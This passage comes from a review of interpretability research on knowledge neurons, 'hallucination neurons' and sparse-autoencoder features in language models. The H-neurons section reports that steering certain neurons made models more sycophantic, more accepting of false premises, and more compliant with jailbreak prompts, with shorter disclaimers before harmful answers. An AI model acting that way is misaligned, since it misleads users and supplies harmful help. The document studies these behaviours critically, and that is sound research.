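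In the synonym test, Niu and colleagues edited the model to change a person's field of work, then asked it for the person's occupation. In the reversal tests, they changed a country's capital or the country a city is the capital of, then asked the reverse question. For example, after changing the capital of Canada from Ottawa to Rome, they prompted the model with "Rome is the capital of". The model passed if it gave "Canada" a higher probability than "Italy". The table combines results from their paper and website.

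| Test | GPT-2 XL | LLaMA-2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| New answer to the edited prompt | 96.4–99.8% | 100% |
| Occupation after editing the field of work | 52.4% | 58.4% |
| Capital after editing "is the capital of" | 23.7% | 33.4% |
| Country after editing "the capital of" | 25.2% | 33.6% |

The edits almost always worked on the original prompt, but often failed when the question changed. In one example, the researchers edited GPT-2 XL to recommend a lawyer for a toothache, but it still recommended a dentist for tooth pain.

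The synonym results are stronger evidence than the reversal results against the idea that these neurons store facts, because no one could coherently accept that Anaxagoras worked in linguistics and still call him a philosopher instead of a linguist. An edit that affects one wording but not its synonym has changed an association between words more than anything we would normally call a belief. The reversal results are less clear, because a person could believe that Canada's capital is called Rome and still answer "Italy" when asked which country has Rome as its capital, since Italy has a capital called Rome too. A model might also store a fact in a form that works in only one direction.

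### An effect without a stored fact

An intervention can show that a neuron affects an answer without supporting the label "stores this fact." The neuron might only signal to later layers that the answer should be a city, or provide a constant input they need to produce any answer.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found a group of neurons that seem to track word patterns rather than facts. Yavuz gave the small model Qwen3-0.6B ten two-option questions about capitals and chose 12 neurons by the effect of zeroing them. Zeroing all 12 reduced the gap between the logits of the correct and incorrect options by 27 per cent, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. From this result alone, the group could plausibly store facts about capitals.

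But replacing the same activations with their values from *other* capital questions had almost no effect. The activations typically varied by only 0.12 between questions, compared with a size of 2.53. A neuron that stored the fact that Paris is the capital of France should be much less active on a question about Sweden, so swapping in the value from the Sweden question should do nearly as much damage as zeroing it. In a second experiment, on questions that combine two facts, swapping in values from unrelated questions did change the answer substantially, which suggests that the swap can detect neurons whose activations depend on the question.

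Yavuz's result shows why suppressing neurons, even with random neurons as a control, cannot rule out that BERT's knowledge neurons are constant. It doesn't show that they are constant, because Yavuz did not use the method of Dai and colleagues.

### The case for knowledge neurons

The challenge by Niu and colleagues has gaps. Even if some neurons track plurals, others could store facts, and the synonym and reversal tests edited whole blocks of weights, not the neurons that Dai and colleagues found. Dai and colleagues also made a more limited claim than the dispute suggests, since they described their studies as preliminary and left open whether BERT could use the stored facts for anything beyond filling in blanks, such as reasoning.

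If suppressing knowledge neurons doesn't change the answer, that isn't decisive either. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, report that different knowledge neurons can store the same fact, so suppressing one set might only make the answer less likely. But suppressing neurons that never stored the fact could also have a weak effect. Removing all the proposed copies together would be a better test.

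The best argument for the original claim is that the effects are selective. Dai and colleagues found the 20 neurons that appeared most often for facts about birthplaces and set their output weights to zero. BERT's perplexity, which rises as the correct words become less likely, went up by 106.6 per cent on prompts about birthplaces and by only 1.1 per cent on other relations. This is hard to explain if the neurons are needed for every answer. *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) found similar neurons in a model that processes images and text. Suppressing them affected the target knowledge and left other knowledge largely intact.

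### Facts, relations or entities

The birthplace experiment is good evidence that some neurons are specific to a relation, but knowledge neurons are supposed to be specific to a fact. Dai and colleagues reported that two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, compared with 0.09 for two facts with different relations, and took this as a sign that the neurons are fairly exclusive.

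However, the dataset contains 27,738 facts, so small overlaps add up. About 27,000 of them have a different relation from any given fact. If the average holds across all pairs:

overlaps per fact ≈ 0.09 × 27,000 ≈ 2,400

overlaps per neuron ≈ 2,400 / 4.13 ≈ 600

On average, each of a fact's neurons would therefore also count as a knowledge neuron for about 600 facts with *other* relations. A few widely shared neurons may account for most of this overlap, and others could still be exclusive to one fact. But the average gives little support to the idea that the search usually finds neurons for single facts.

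Later studies also question that idea. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) argues that models often store more facts than they have neurons, so a single neuron must be associated with several facts. It also reports that unrelated facts can activate the same neuron. *Knowledge Localization* (2024) concludes that assuming a few neurons hold each fact is too rigid and neglects the role of attention.

*On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) found groups of neurons whose activations correlate with one relation. Deactivating more of these neurons impaired recall of more facts, and some interfered with other relations. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) describes a single neuron that helps a model name the capitals of American states. In most examples, steering it changed the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas".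 Because the neuron has this effect across many states, it is unlikely to store the fact about Austin.

The strongest recent evidence for specific neurons concerns people and places. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, studied 200 well-known entities in Qwen2.5-7B. They varied the prompt around each name and looked for the neuron whose activation was highest and most consistent. For 99 per cent of the entities, this neuron was in the first six of 28 layers, whereas the BERT neurons were mostly near the last layer.

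Multiplying the Obama neuron's activation by −3 reduced a measure of the model's recall about Obama from 1.0 to 0.123, but recall about Trump fell only to 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed a test for this kind of selective effect. Multiplying by a negative number reverses a neuron's contribution rather than just removing it, so ordinary ablation might have had a weaker effect.

The team also replaced names in questions with "X" and activated the named entity's neuron at the "X". They used neurons that had passed the suppression test and questions that the model answered correctly when the name was included. A correct answer was among the model's five most likely next tokens 63.3 per cent of the time, compared with 1.8 per cent when they activated another entity's neuron. They chose the activation strength separately for each entity, which may make the result look better than a fixed strength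 would. The same neuron usually responded to misspellings and other versions of a name, so it probably isn't tracking one string of letters.

This is good evidence for the label "Obama", but not for "Obama's wife is Michelle", because the neuron seems to help the model retrieve many facts about Obama. The results were weaker in the six other models that Yona and colleagues tested, so even neurons for entities may not exist in all language models.

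### The same neurons for many facts

In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) argues that neurons chosen by integrated gradients direct information rather than store it. Balogh scored the neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Small on 20 factual prompts and took the top 20 for each. Eight neurons each appeared in the top 20 for 16 to 19 of the prompts, although the answers included words as different as "Paris" and "Jupiter". Zeroing the top 20 neurons increased the probability of the correct answer by an average of 8 percentage points. Balogh attributes this to the neurons promoting common words such as "the", which compete with the answer.

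This single study tested one layer of a small model on a few prompts, and it doesn't closely reproduce the original method. According to the formula, zeroing any single high-scoring neuron should make the correct answer less likely. The opposite result suggests either that the 20 neurons interact strongly or that the ranking included neurons with large negative scores. The preprint doesn't describe a check across paraphrases, but one might not have helped, since a neuron that is important for nearly every prompt would pass it.

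Niu and colleagues found four of the eight recurring neurons when they searched the same model for neurons linked to pronoun and verb agreement, which gives the overlap some independent support. The layer has 3,072 neurons, so chance would produce almost no matches. At least in GPT-2 Small, the search for knowledge neurons seems to select some neurons for their general roles in predicting words. BERT may differ because it can use the words on both sides of a blank, and Balogh leaves open whether BERT's knowledge neurons store facts.

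## Hallucination neurons and over-compliance

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for neurons that predict *hallucinations*, meaning plausible but false statements, and found a small set in each of six language models. Changing these neurons' activations also made the models more or less willing to accept false premises and help with harmful requests. Gao and colleagues concluded that the neurons encode *over-compliance*, a tendency to satisfy a request at the expense of truth or safety, and that hallucination is one result of it.

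### Finding neurons that predict false answers

The researchers had each model answer general-knowledge questions from the TriviaQA dataset, with ten attempts per question. They kept 1,000 questions that the model always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly without declining. This removed lucky guesses and occasional slips. Every response in the training data was also an attempted answer, so the classifier could not simply learn to distinguish answers from refusals. GPT-4o marked the tokens that contained the answer.

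The next step was to measure how much each neuron contributed at each token, using a measure called CETT:

CETT = length of (n × w_out) / length of the whole feedforward block's output

A neuron with an activation of 3 and output weights of length 0.5 has a CETT of (3 × 0.5) / 30 = 0.05 if the block's output has length 30. The formula uses only lengths, so an activation of −3 gives the same result. CETT therefore measures how much a neuron adds to the residual stream, but not which words it promotes.

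Gao and colleagues averaged each neuron's CETT over the answer tokens and, separately, over the other tokens. They trained a linear classifier to distinguish the answer tokens of false responses from everything else. They used an L1 penalty, which penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values and sets most weights to exactly zero. The neurons with positive weights are the *H-neurons*.

The researchers tested the classifier on new responses, half of them false, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. The questions came from TriviaQA, NQ-Open (web questions), BioASQ (biomedical questions) and NonExist, a set of questions about invented things. The table gives the classifier's accuracy in per cent and, in brackets, the accuracy of a classifier that used the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

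| Model | H-neurons per 100,000 neurons | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | BioASQ | NonExist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 35 | 78.4 (61.7) | 71.5 (56.1) | 75.5 (59.4) | 91.1 (80.9) |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 1 | 81.0 (61.1) | 71.3 (56.8) | 69.5 (52.8) | 86.6 (57.4) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 10 | 76.9 (62.0) | 70.7 (59.7) | 71.0 (56.0) | 71.9 (56.9) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 18 | 83.6 (65.2) | 68.6 (58.5) | 72.0 (61.8) | 95.9 (58.2) |
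| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 70.1 (56.1) | 63.3 (53.0) | 66.0 (52.9) | 43.1 (50.6) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1 | 82.7 (68.4) | 67.2 (58.9) | 74.3 (66.9) | 96.7 (69.6) |

The H-neurons beat random neurons by 7 to 20 points on the three sets of real questions. The classifier was trained only on TriviaQA, so its accuracy on biomedical questions is good evidence that it learned more than the quirks of that dataset. The exception is Llama-3.1-8B, whose classifier did worse than chance on questions about invented things.

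The classifier transfers less well to other kinds of task. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) trained similar classifiers in six domains, including law, finance and computer code. They measured AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen false answer above a randomly chosen correct one (0.5 is chance). It averaged 0.783 within the training domain and 0.563 in other domains. Vaddi and Vaddi interpret this drop as a sign that each domain has its own hallucination neurons. But the domains also differ in format, so the classifiers may partly track the type of answer the model has to give. Transfer was best between law and science, which both used multiple-choice questions.

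### A small set, but not the only one

An L1 penalty can make a set of neurons look more special than it is. Suppose two neurons always contribute equally. A weight of 2 on one gives the same predictions as a weight of 1 on each, and the penalty is 2 either way, so the classifier might keep either neuron and drop the other.

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, selected 22 neurons in Gemma 3 4B across three datasets. Of these, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with a neuron that the classifier had left out. When the researchers repeated the selection on resampled data, two runs shared on average only 45 to 69 per cent of the neurons that either had selected. No neuron was selected for all three datasets.

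In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared selected and random neurons in four models answering medical questions. The selected neurons predicted hallucinations better in groups of fewer than about 50, but at about 300 neurons the random groups did as well. So the H-neurons are a compact way to detect hallucinations, but many other neurons carry the same information.

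### From hallucination to over-compliance

To find out what the neurons do, Gao and colleagues multiplied their activations by a factor between 0 and 3, which is a form of steering. They then measured how often each model complied in four situations:

- In *FalseQA*, a question has a false premise, such as that cats have feathers. The model complies if it answers without correcting the premise.
- In *FaithEval*, a passage contains false information. The model complies if it gives the passage's answer instead of the true one.
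- In *Sycophancy*, the user responds to the model's answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The model complies if it replaces a correct answer with a wrong one.
- In *Jailbreak*, a prompt tries to get past the model's safety training with one of 390 forbidden questions. The model complies if it provides harmful information.

Compliance generally rose with the scaling factor on all four benchmarks. The average slope was about 3.03 for the three smaller models and 2.40 for the three larger ones. These slopes are probably in percentage points per unit of the scaling factor, in which case raising the factor from 0 to 3 increased compliance by about nine points in the smaller models and seven in the larger ones. The rise was not always steady. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, sycophancy rose at first and then fell.

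The original label doesn't explain all of this. If the neurons only made a model say false things, amplifying them should not make it explain how to build a weapon, since harmful instructions can be accurate. The table shows how amplifying the neurons should change compliance under each of four explanations.

| Benchmark | Causing false statements | Over-compliance | Tendency to answer at all | Trust in the prompt |
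|---|---|---|---|---|
| FalseQA | rises | rises | rises | rises |
| FaithEval | rises | rises | no change | rises |
| Sycophancy | rises | rises | no change | rises |
| Jailbreak | no change | rises | rises | no change |

The best argument for the new label is that only over-compliance predicts a rise on all four benchmarks. But the case against the old label depends heavily on Jailbreak, the only benchmark that doesn't involve factual accuracy. The researchers also scaled all of a model's H-neurons together. If some of them affect trust in the prompt and others affect refusals, scaling the group could raise compliance on every benchmark even though no single neuron encodes over-compliance.

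Research on attention heads makes a shared mechanism more plausible. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) reports heads that contribute to both sycophancy and lying. When the researchers ablated every attention head in Phi-4 and then restored one of these shared heads, the sycophancy rate rose from 1 to 41 per cent. In Mistral-7B, restoring the heads never changed the rate.

### Scaling random neurons

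Gao and colleagues used random neurons as a baseline for detection but did not report scaling them, so their results don't show whether amplifying a few dozen randomly chosen neurons would make a model more compliant.

*We Scaled 38 Hallucination Neurons* describes Nguyen's independent replication on Gemma 3 4B, which filled this gap. The classifier selected 38 neurons and judged 76.5 per cent of new answers correctly. *Week 2*, Nguyen's progress report from March 2026, reports that raising the scaling factor from 0 to 3 increased compliance on FaithEval from 64.2 to 70.5 per cent. The slope was 2.09 points per unit, compared with 0.02 for eight sets of random neurons. On FalseQA, compliance rose by 4.8 points, and three random sets again had little effect. This is one person's work on one model, published on a personal website, but it is good evidence that the choice of neurons matters.

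Compliance varied with the scaling factor on only 138 of the 1,000 FaithEval questions, so the whole change in the average came from those. At every scaling factor, the model complied on 600 of the other questions and did not comply on the remaining 262.

Having a larger effect than random neurons also doesn't prove that a neuron's label is right. *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* reports that ablating 200 SAE features changed when a model refused to answer far more than ablating random features did. But on questions about entities the model knew, the share of wrong answers rose from 62 to 77 per cent, and the share of correct ones fell from 8 per cent to zero. The ablation made the model invent answers without improving its judgement about when to answer.

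### Damage to the model

Scaling might also raise compliance by damaging the model. A model that has lost some of its knowledge would accept more false premises, and one that has lost some of its safety training would answer more harmful questions. Gao and colleagues partly guarded against this by setting the strength of the L1 penalty to balance detection accuracy with the model's performance on TriviaQA with the selected neurons suppressed. But they did not test general abilities after amplification. Neither did Cavus and colleagues or Nguyen in March, and both papers describe this as an important gap.

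*Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026), a study of invented references, included a basic check of this kind. At least 97 per cent of outputs were still in the required format after each intervention. This check would show whether the model had stopped working, but not whether it had lost factual knowledge.

### Harmful answers cut short

Nguyen's replication casts the most doubt on Jailbreak, the benchmark that best separates the two labels. Gao and colleagues stopped each response after 256 tokens. When Nguyen used the same limit on a different set of 500 harmful prompts, compliance rose by 6.2 points as the scaling factor went from 0 to 3. With a limit of 5,000 tokens, it rose only from 30.4 to 33.4 per cent, which could be due to chance.

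This happened because Gemma often began with a long disclaimer before the harmful content. These disclaimers were longest when the neurons were silent, so the shorter limit often cut the response off before the harmful part. Amplifying the neurons shortened the disclaimers, so more of the harmful content fitted within the limit. The same problem could have affected the original results, though Nguyen tested only one of the six models.

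The neurons may still affect how harmful the answers are. Using a graded scale, Nguyen found that the share of highly actionable answers rose from 3.8 to 14.0 per cent. However, the later *Gemma 3 4B Results Ledger* shows that the result depends on the grader. The number of harmful answers clearly rose under one version of the grader, but only a measure of severity clearly rose under another. The only random set of neurons tested with the second version had no clear effect, but its uncertainty range overlapped with that of the H-neurons.

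If this pattern holds, "leaves out caveats" might be a better label than "over-compliance". It would explain the shorter disclaimers, and also the FalseQA result, since correcting a false premise is a kind of caveat. But it wouldn't explain why the model chose different answers on FaithEval.

### What the model complies with

The FaithEval result counts against the idea that the neurons control how willing the model is to answer. The model had to choose an option, so being more willing to answer would not make it favour the passage's answer over the true one.

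But the wording of Nguyen's prompt is also a problem for the over-compliance explanation. The prompt instructed the model to rely on its own knowledge if the passage conflicted with established facts, so a more compliant model should have ignored the false passage. Amplifying the neurons instead made the model follow the passage more often, which fits trust in the prompt's factual claims better than obedience to the user.

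When a second version of the prompt asked for the exact text of the answer, Nguyen found that amplification increased compliance, but only after correcting the scores. The original scores had shown a decrease because the scoring program expected an option letter, and the number of answers it could not parse rose from 9 to 150. Most of these answers contained the text of an option, as the prompt had requested. The model may have been following instructions more closely, or the change in format may have been a side effect of strong scaling. The *Results Ledger* leaves open whether the neurons affect the model's trust in the passage or its preference for writing out answers, or whether amplifying them degrades the model generally.

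A prompt that tells the model to write "I don't know" unless it is certain would help distinguish these explanations. When the model is unsure, amplifying the neurons should make it write "I don't know" more often if they encode compliance, and less often if they encode a tendency to answer.

### Whether suppression reduces false answers

If these neurons encode over-compliance and over-compliance causes hallucination, suppressing them should reduce false answers. Gao and colleagues measured compliance but did not report how scaling the neurons' activations changed the rate of hallucination on ordinary questions.

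Vaddi and Vaddi did measure this, in three models and six domains. Setting the H-neurons to zero changed the hallucination rate by 0.19 percentage points, and tripling their activations changed it by 0.06. Neither change was statistically significant. Vankadaru and colleagues found that steering H-neurons in medical models had no reliable advantage over steering random neurons in any of 16 combinations of model and dataset. However, most of the tasks in these two studies offered a fixed set of answers. A model that can't identify the correct option has to guess, so reducing its over-compliance would not help much.

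Open-ended questions should be a better test, but the results so far are hard to interpret. When Cavus and colleagues set nine neurons in Gemma 3 4B to zero, accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 49.6 to 47.2 per cent. Zeroing random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2 per cent, so more than half of the fall may have nothing to do with hallucination. Cavus and colleagues also counted refusals as wrong answers, so the score would not improve if suppression led the model to say "I don't know" instead of guessing wrongly. Counting refusals separately would show whether this happened.

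A label based on what neurons predict can be wrong about the direction of their effect. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) identified ten "sycophancy neurons" in Qwen3-4B. Doubling their activations made the model *less* sycophantic, and it corrected the user's wrong premise in 36 of 50 new prompts, up from 22.

### Neurons in the base models

Gao and colleagues also asked when in training the H-neurons arise. Developers first train a base model to predict text, then train it further to follow instructions. The researchers applied the classifiers they had built for the instruction-following models, unchanged, to the base models. The AUROC was well above chance for all six models on TriviaQA, NQ-Open and BioASQ, and above 0.86 for the two Mistral models on TriviaQA.

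They then ranked all neurons by how much instruction training had changed their weights, from 0 for the most changed to 1 for the least. The H-neurons' average rank was about 0.97 in Mistral-Small and above 0.58 in the Gemma and Llama models, while random neurons would be expected to average 0.5. Instruction training had therefore changed most H-neurons less than the typical neuron, though a neuron can still take on a new role if the layers before it change.

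This is good evidence that the neurons already predict false answers after pre-training, but it supports the label "hallucination" more than "over-compliance". Gao and colleagues did not scale the neurons' activations in the base models, so they have not shown that the neurons affect compliance there. A base model can continue a false passage or agree with a mistaken speaker without being trained to satisfy a user. If amplifying the neurons made it do so more often, treating the prompt as reliable would be a more natural explanation than over-compliance.

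## Sparse-autoencoder features labelled "reasoning" and "AI self-disclaimer"

Like "over-compliance", some labels for SAE features name a behaviour rather than a topic. Two of these, "reasoning" and "AI self-disclaimer", did badly in tests in 2026. SAE features often have cleaner top examples than neurons, but a behaviour tends to come with its own vocabulary. A model working through a problem often writes "wait" or "let", so a feature that tracks only those words can still be far more active on reasoning than on other text.

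### Choosing features by contrast

Many language models write out their working, or *chain of thought*, before they answer. Researchers commonly look for reasoning features by running a model on chains of thought and on ordinary text, then picking the features that are much more active on the chains of thought. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, examined what features chosen this way respond to.

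They took their reasoning text from worked solutions to hard mathematics problems and from a more general set of questions and answers, and their ordinary text from the Pile. For each text, they recorded a feature's highest activation at any token. They then measured the gap between the two kinds of text with Cohen's d:

d = (mean on reasoning text − mean on ordinary text) / pooled standard deviation

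For each combination of model, layer and reasoning dataset, they kept up to 100 features with the highest d. The main experiments used 14 combinations, covering three layers in each of two Gemma 3 models and one layer of a Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1.

An invented feature shows how easily a cue word can pass this selection. Suppose that the feature has an activation of 10 on "wait" and 0 on everything else, and that "wait" occurs in 30 per cent of the reasoning texts and 1 per cent of the ordinary ones:

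mean on reasoning text = 0.30 × 10 = 3.0

mean on ordinary text = 0.01 × 10 = 0.1

pooled standard deviation ≈ 3.32

d = (3.0 − 0.1) / 3.32 ≈ 0.87

In the first version of the paper, from January 2026, the top 100 features had an average d between 0.68 and 1.02, depending on the configuration. The "wait" feature's d would be typical of this group, although the feature does not activate on 70 per cent of the reasoning texts. Using the highest activation in each text raises its d, because a single "wait" counts as much as activity throughout the text.

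Short texts may also have favoured features that respond to cue words. In the first version, the researchers cut every text to 64 tokens. A chain of thought often starts by restating the problem, so the sample would contain many phrases like "I need to figure out" and little of the deduction that follows. A feature active only in the middle of a proof could have failed to reach the top 100.

### Why sparsity favours cue words

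The later version of the paper, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML, adds a theoretical reason to expect cue words. Ma and colleagues treat the model's activation on reasoning text as the sum of a cue and everything else about the reasoning:

h = a·v₁ + b·g

Here v₁ is a single direction for the cue, which always has strength a. The vector g varies randomly from text to text and is spread evenly over many other directions, with an average squared length of 1. The SAE has a feature for each direction, and its activations minimise the squared reconstruction error plus λ times their total size.

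If all the directions are perpendicular, the best solution for the SAE is to move each component towards zero by λ/2 and set any component smaller than λ/2 to exactly zero. A strong cue therefore survives, but variation spread across many small components can disappear even if it is large in total.

For example, if a = b = 1 and λ = 0.5, each component shrinks by 0.25. The cue falls from 1 to 0.75 and keeps 56 per cent of its squared length. If the rest of the reasoning is spread over 4 directions, its components have a typical size of 0.5, and the SAE keeps about 42 per cent of their squared length. Over 100 directions, the typical size is 0.1, and the SAE keeps about 0.2 per cent.

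Some SAEs have no such penalty and instead keep a fixed number of the largest components, K. Ma and colleagues show that these lose the diffuse part as well. With m directions, the share they recover is on average at most:

(K / m) × (2 ln(2m) + 2)

If K is 50 and m is 10,000, that is about 11 per cent.

The argument depends heavily on the assumption that reasoning is spread over many directions. If the model represented a strong signal for "this step was wrong" along one direction, the same mathematics would predict that an SAE keeps it. Haiku's representation of character count varies mostly within six dimensions, so models do represent some things compactly. Ma and colleagues call the analysis stylised and say that it doesn't fully describe how SAEs train. The analysis explains how cue features could come to dominate, but only experiments can show whether a particular feature is a cue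 feature.

### Inserting cue words into ordinary text

Ma and colleagues found the words and short phrases that most activated each feature in the reasoning text, then inserted a few into ordinary text. In some runs they put three words at the start, scattered them through the text or replaced random words with them. In others they inserted two- or three-word phrases, or single words along with the words that usually precede them. A few stray words should hardly affect a feature that tracks reasoning.

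They measured the change with Cohen's d again, this time comparing the ordinary texts with and without the insertions, and classified each feature by its largest effect. For the invented "wait" feature, putting "wait" at the start of every text would raise the average activation from 0.1 to 10, which gives a d of about 14 (0.8 counts as large).

The first version of *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* reported that 59 to 94 per cent of features responded to the insertions. The ICML version lowers this to 45 to 90 per cent and increases the number of configurations from 20 to 22. The new range fits the 14 main configurations, but not all 22. In the appendix, the figure is 43 per cent for two configurations with Gemma 2 models, and 95 and 96 per cent for two that ranked features by measures other than Cohen's d.

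The first version's abstract described the response as "strong activation", but the count included any statistically significant effect with a d of at least 0.2, which is small. The ICML appendix gives a breakdown for three additional models:

| Model | Reasoning text | Large effect | Medium | Small | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | mathematics | 37% | 18% | 28% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | general | 26% | 17% | 24% | 33% |
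| Gemma-2-9B | mathematics | 8% | 9% | 29% | 54% |
| Gemma-2-9B | general | 6% | 4% | 33% | 57% |
| Gemma-2-2B | mathematics | 2% | 18% | 36% | 44% |
| Gemma-2-2B | general | 1% | 7% | 35% | 57% |

Single words and short phrases therefore seem to explain many of the Llama features but few of the Gemma 2 features. In the first version's main experiments, with Gemma 3 and the DeepSeek-trained Llama, 25 to 65 per cent of features had a large effect.

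Inserted words can produce a large d and still activate a feature much less than reasoning text does, because d divides the change in activation by the spread among ordinary texts, which may be small. If that spread is 0.5, a rise from 0.1 to 0.6 gives a d of 1, even if the feature averages 3 on reasoning text. Most of such a feature's activation on reasoning text would come from something other than the inserted words.

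A second measure in the appendix does not have this problem. Ma and colleagues calculated how much of each feature's total activation fell on the 30 tokens that activated it most. Depending on the configuration, those tokens accounted for more than half of the activation in 30 to 78 per cent of features. This suggests that many "reasoning" features respond mostly to a few words, while the rest, which are a majority in some configurations, respond to something broader.

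### Counterexamples written by a language model

Features that did not respond to inserted words might still track a style of writing. To test this, Ma and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro the texts that activated a feature most, with the activation at each token, and asked it to propose what the feature detects. Gemini then wrote two kinds of counterexample:

- ordinary text that has the proposed pattern but contains no reasoning;
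- reasoning that avoids the pattern.

The researchers tested each counterexample by running the text through the model. In the first version, ordinary text counted as a counterexample if it activated the feature at more than half of the feature's highest activation on reasoning text. Reasoning text counted if the activation stayed below a twentieth of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three successful examples of each kind.

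In one example from the first version, a complaint about a noisy coffee machine that begins "Okay, the biggest issue" activates a supposed reasoning feature, while the start of a proof about rational numbers does not. Many of the features seemed to respond to openings such as "Let's break down" or "Alright, so", and others to formal phrases such as "We are given".

In the ICML version, the reasoning counterexamples are paraphrases of the passages that activated the feature most. This is a better test than using a new proof, which differs from the original passages in subject as well as style. A good paraphrase changes only the wording and keeps the reasoning, so if the activation falls sharply, the feature was probably tracking the wording.

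Ma and colleagues analysed 248 features in the main configurations, and none passed. None of the 196 features in the first version passed either, nor did any of another 117 from Llama-3.1-8B and the Gemma 2 models. Gemini classified 100 of those 117 as false leads with high confidence, meaning it had repeatedly found working counterexamples.

These results are strong evidence against the label "reasoning", taken literally, but weaker evidence against narrower labels, because Ma and colleagues require a genuine reasoning feature to be active on reasoning across many subjects. A feature that tracked only backtracking, or only proofs by cases, would fail this test even though it tracked a real part of reasoning. A feature that represented reasoning only in combination with others would also fail, as the researchers acknowledge.

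A result of zero out of 365 also makes it unclear whether any feature could pass. Gemini needs only a few successes, and most features probably have some odd inputs that activate them. Running the same test on features whose labels are well established, such as Haiku's break predictors, would help answer this. If those failed too, the test would mainly show that no short label fits an SAE feature exactly.

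### Features that lengthen reasoning when amplified

The best evidence on the other side comes from steering. Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, looked for SAE features that are active around the words associated with human reasoning that reasoning models consistently use. They found some whose activations seemed to match uncertainty, exploratory thinking and reflection. Amplifying these features raised results on reasoning benchmarks by 2.2 per cent and made the reasoning traces 20.5 per cent longer. They also report that models without reasoning abilities lack these features.

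That comparison doesn't help much to distinguish reasoning from its vocabulary. Models trained to reason also write "wait" and "alternatively" far more often than other models do, so they could develop features for these words whether or not the features contribute to the reasoning.

Ma and colleagues also tried steering Gemma 3 12B. In the first version, they took the three features with the highest d on mathematics and added each one's direction at twice its highest activation on reasoning text. The table gives accuracy in per cent on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

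| Feature amplified | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| none | 26.7 | 37.9 |
| 1053 | 20.0 | 13.6 |
| 0 | 10.0 | 20.2 |
| 578 | 26.7 | 33.3 |

A fall from 37.9 to 13.6 per cent is large, though the first version describes these changes as minimal or slightly negative. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would give about 25 per cent. Two of the features took the model below that level, which suggests that it often failed to give a usable answer. The steering may have been too strong, in which case the result is weak evidence about whether the features take part in reasoning at their normal strength.

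### Whether the two results conflict

Ma and colleagues used an SAE from Galichin and colleagues for the DeepSeek-trained Llama, so the two studies overlap more than their conclusions suggest. In the first version, inserted words affected 77 per cent of the SAE's top features for mathematics and 59 per cent of those for general questions, and all 40 features that went on to the counterexample test failed. But Ma and colleagues ranked the features by Cohen's d, so these may not be the ones that Galichin and colleagues amplified.

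Both results could be correct even if the features were the same. Ma and colleagues mainly tested what activates a feature, while Galichin and colleagues' benchmark results concern what the feature does when amplified. Suppose the invented "wait" feature also makes the model more likely to *write* "wait". The model has learned that a check or a new attempt usually follows this word, so it writes a longer answer and sometimes corrects a mistake. The feature would then improve reasoning even though it represents only a word.

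Ma and colleagues cite an experiment by Muennighoff and colleagues in which replacing the marker that ends a model's thinking with "wait" substantially improved its accuracy on competition mathematics. This suggests that a word can help a model reason without containing the reasoning itself.

The conflict is therefore about the label. "Reflection" could fairly describe what a feature leads to even if it poorly describes what the feature tracks. The studies would disagree about facts only if someone claimed that amplifying the feature helps by strengthening an internal process of reflection, rather than by changing which words the model writes.

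A researcher could directly test whether the feature only promotes cue words by amplifying it while preventing the model from writing "wait", "alternatively" and similar words. If accuracy still rose, the feature would be doing more than promoting those words. If the benefit disappeared, the cue-word explanation would be much more likely, though the model might also need some of these words to express a change of mind.

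It would also help to compare the steered model with an unsteered one that has "wait" inserted until its traces are 20.5 per cent longer. If both improve equally, we need not suppose that the feature has a special role. The effect is small, so this comparison would need many questions and repeated runs. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so one extra correct answer adds 3.3 percentage points. Ma and colleagues also note that Galichin and colleagues found that amplifying some features reduced performance, so researchers should choose the features on one benchmark and measure the gain on another.

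Another approach is to move the features without adding any words. *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, by Chen, Plaat and van Stein, used activation patching to copy features from runs with a chain of thought into runs without one, in two small Pythia models working on school mathematics problems. If the answer improves without the model writing more, longer traces can't explain the improvement. The copied features might still encode the fact that a chain of thought came before, so a control should use features from a chain of thought about a different problem.

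Steering could also target something more specific than length. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, by Fang, Wang and colleagues, focuses on separate strategies, such as backtracking and cross-verification. If a feature labelled "backtracking" made the model return to earlier steps more often but did not make it verify its answers more often, that would support the label better than a longer trace would.

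### Steering the "AI self-disclaimer" feature

Unlike the reasoning features, which mostly failed on the input side, the feature labelled "AI self-disclaimer" failed on the output side. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* tested this feature in May 2026 in Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba.

The feature's top examples are answers that contain statements like "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions, but". They came from Qwen's own answers to twenty open questions, such as "What fascinates you?", rather than from a large text collection, so they could show only the kinds of text Qwen writes in reply to such questions. The BERT study had a similar problem with narrow collections.

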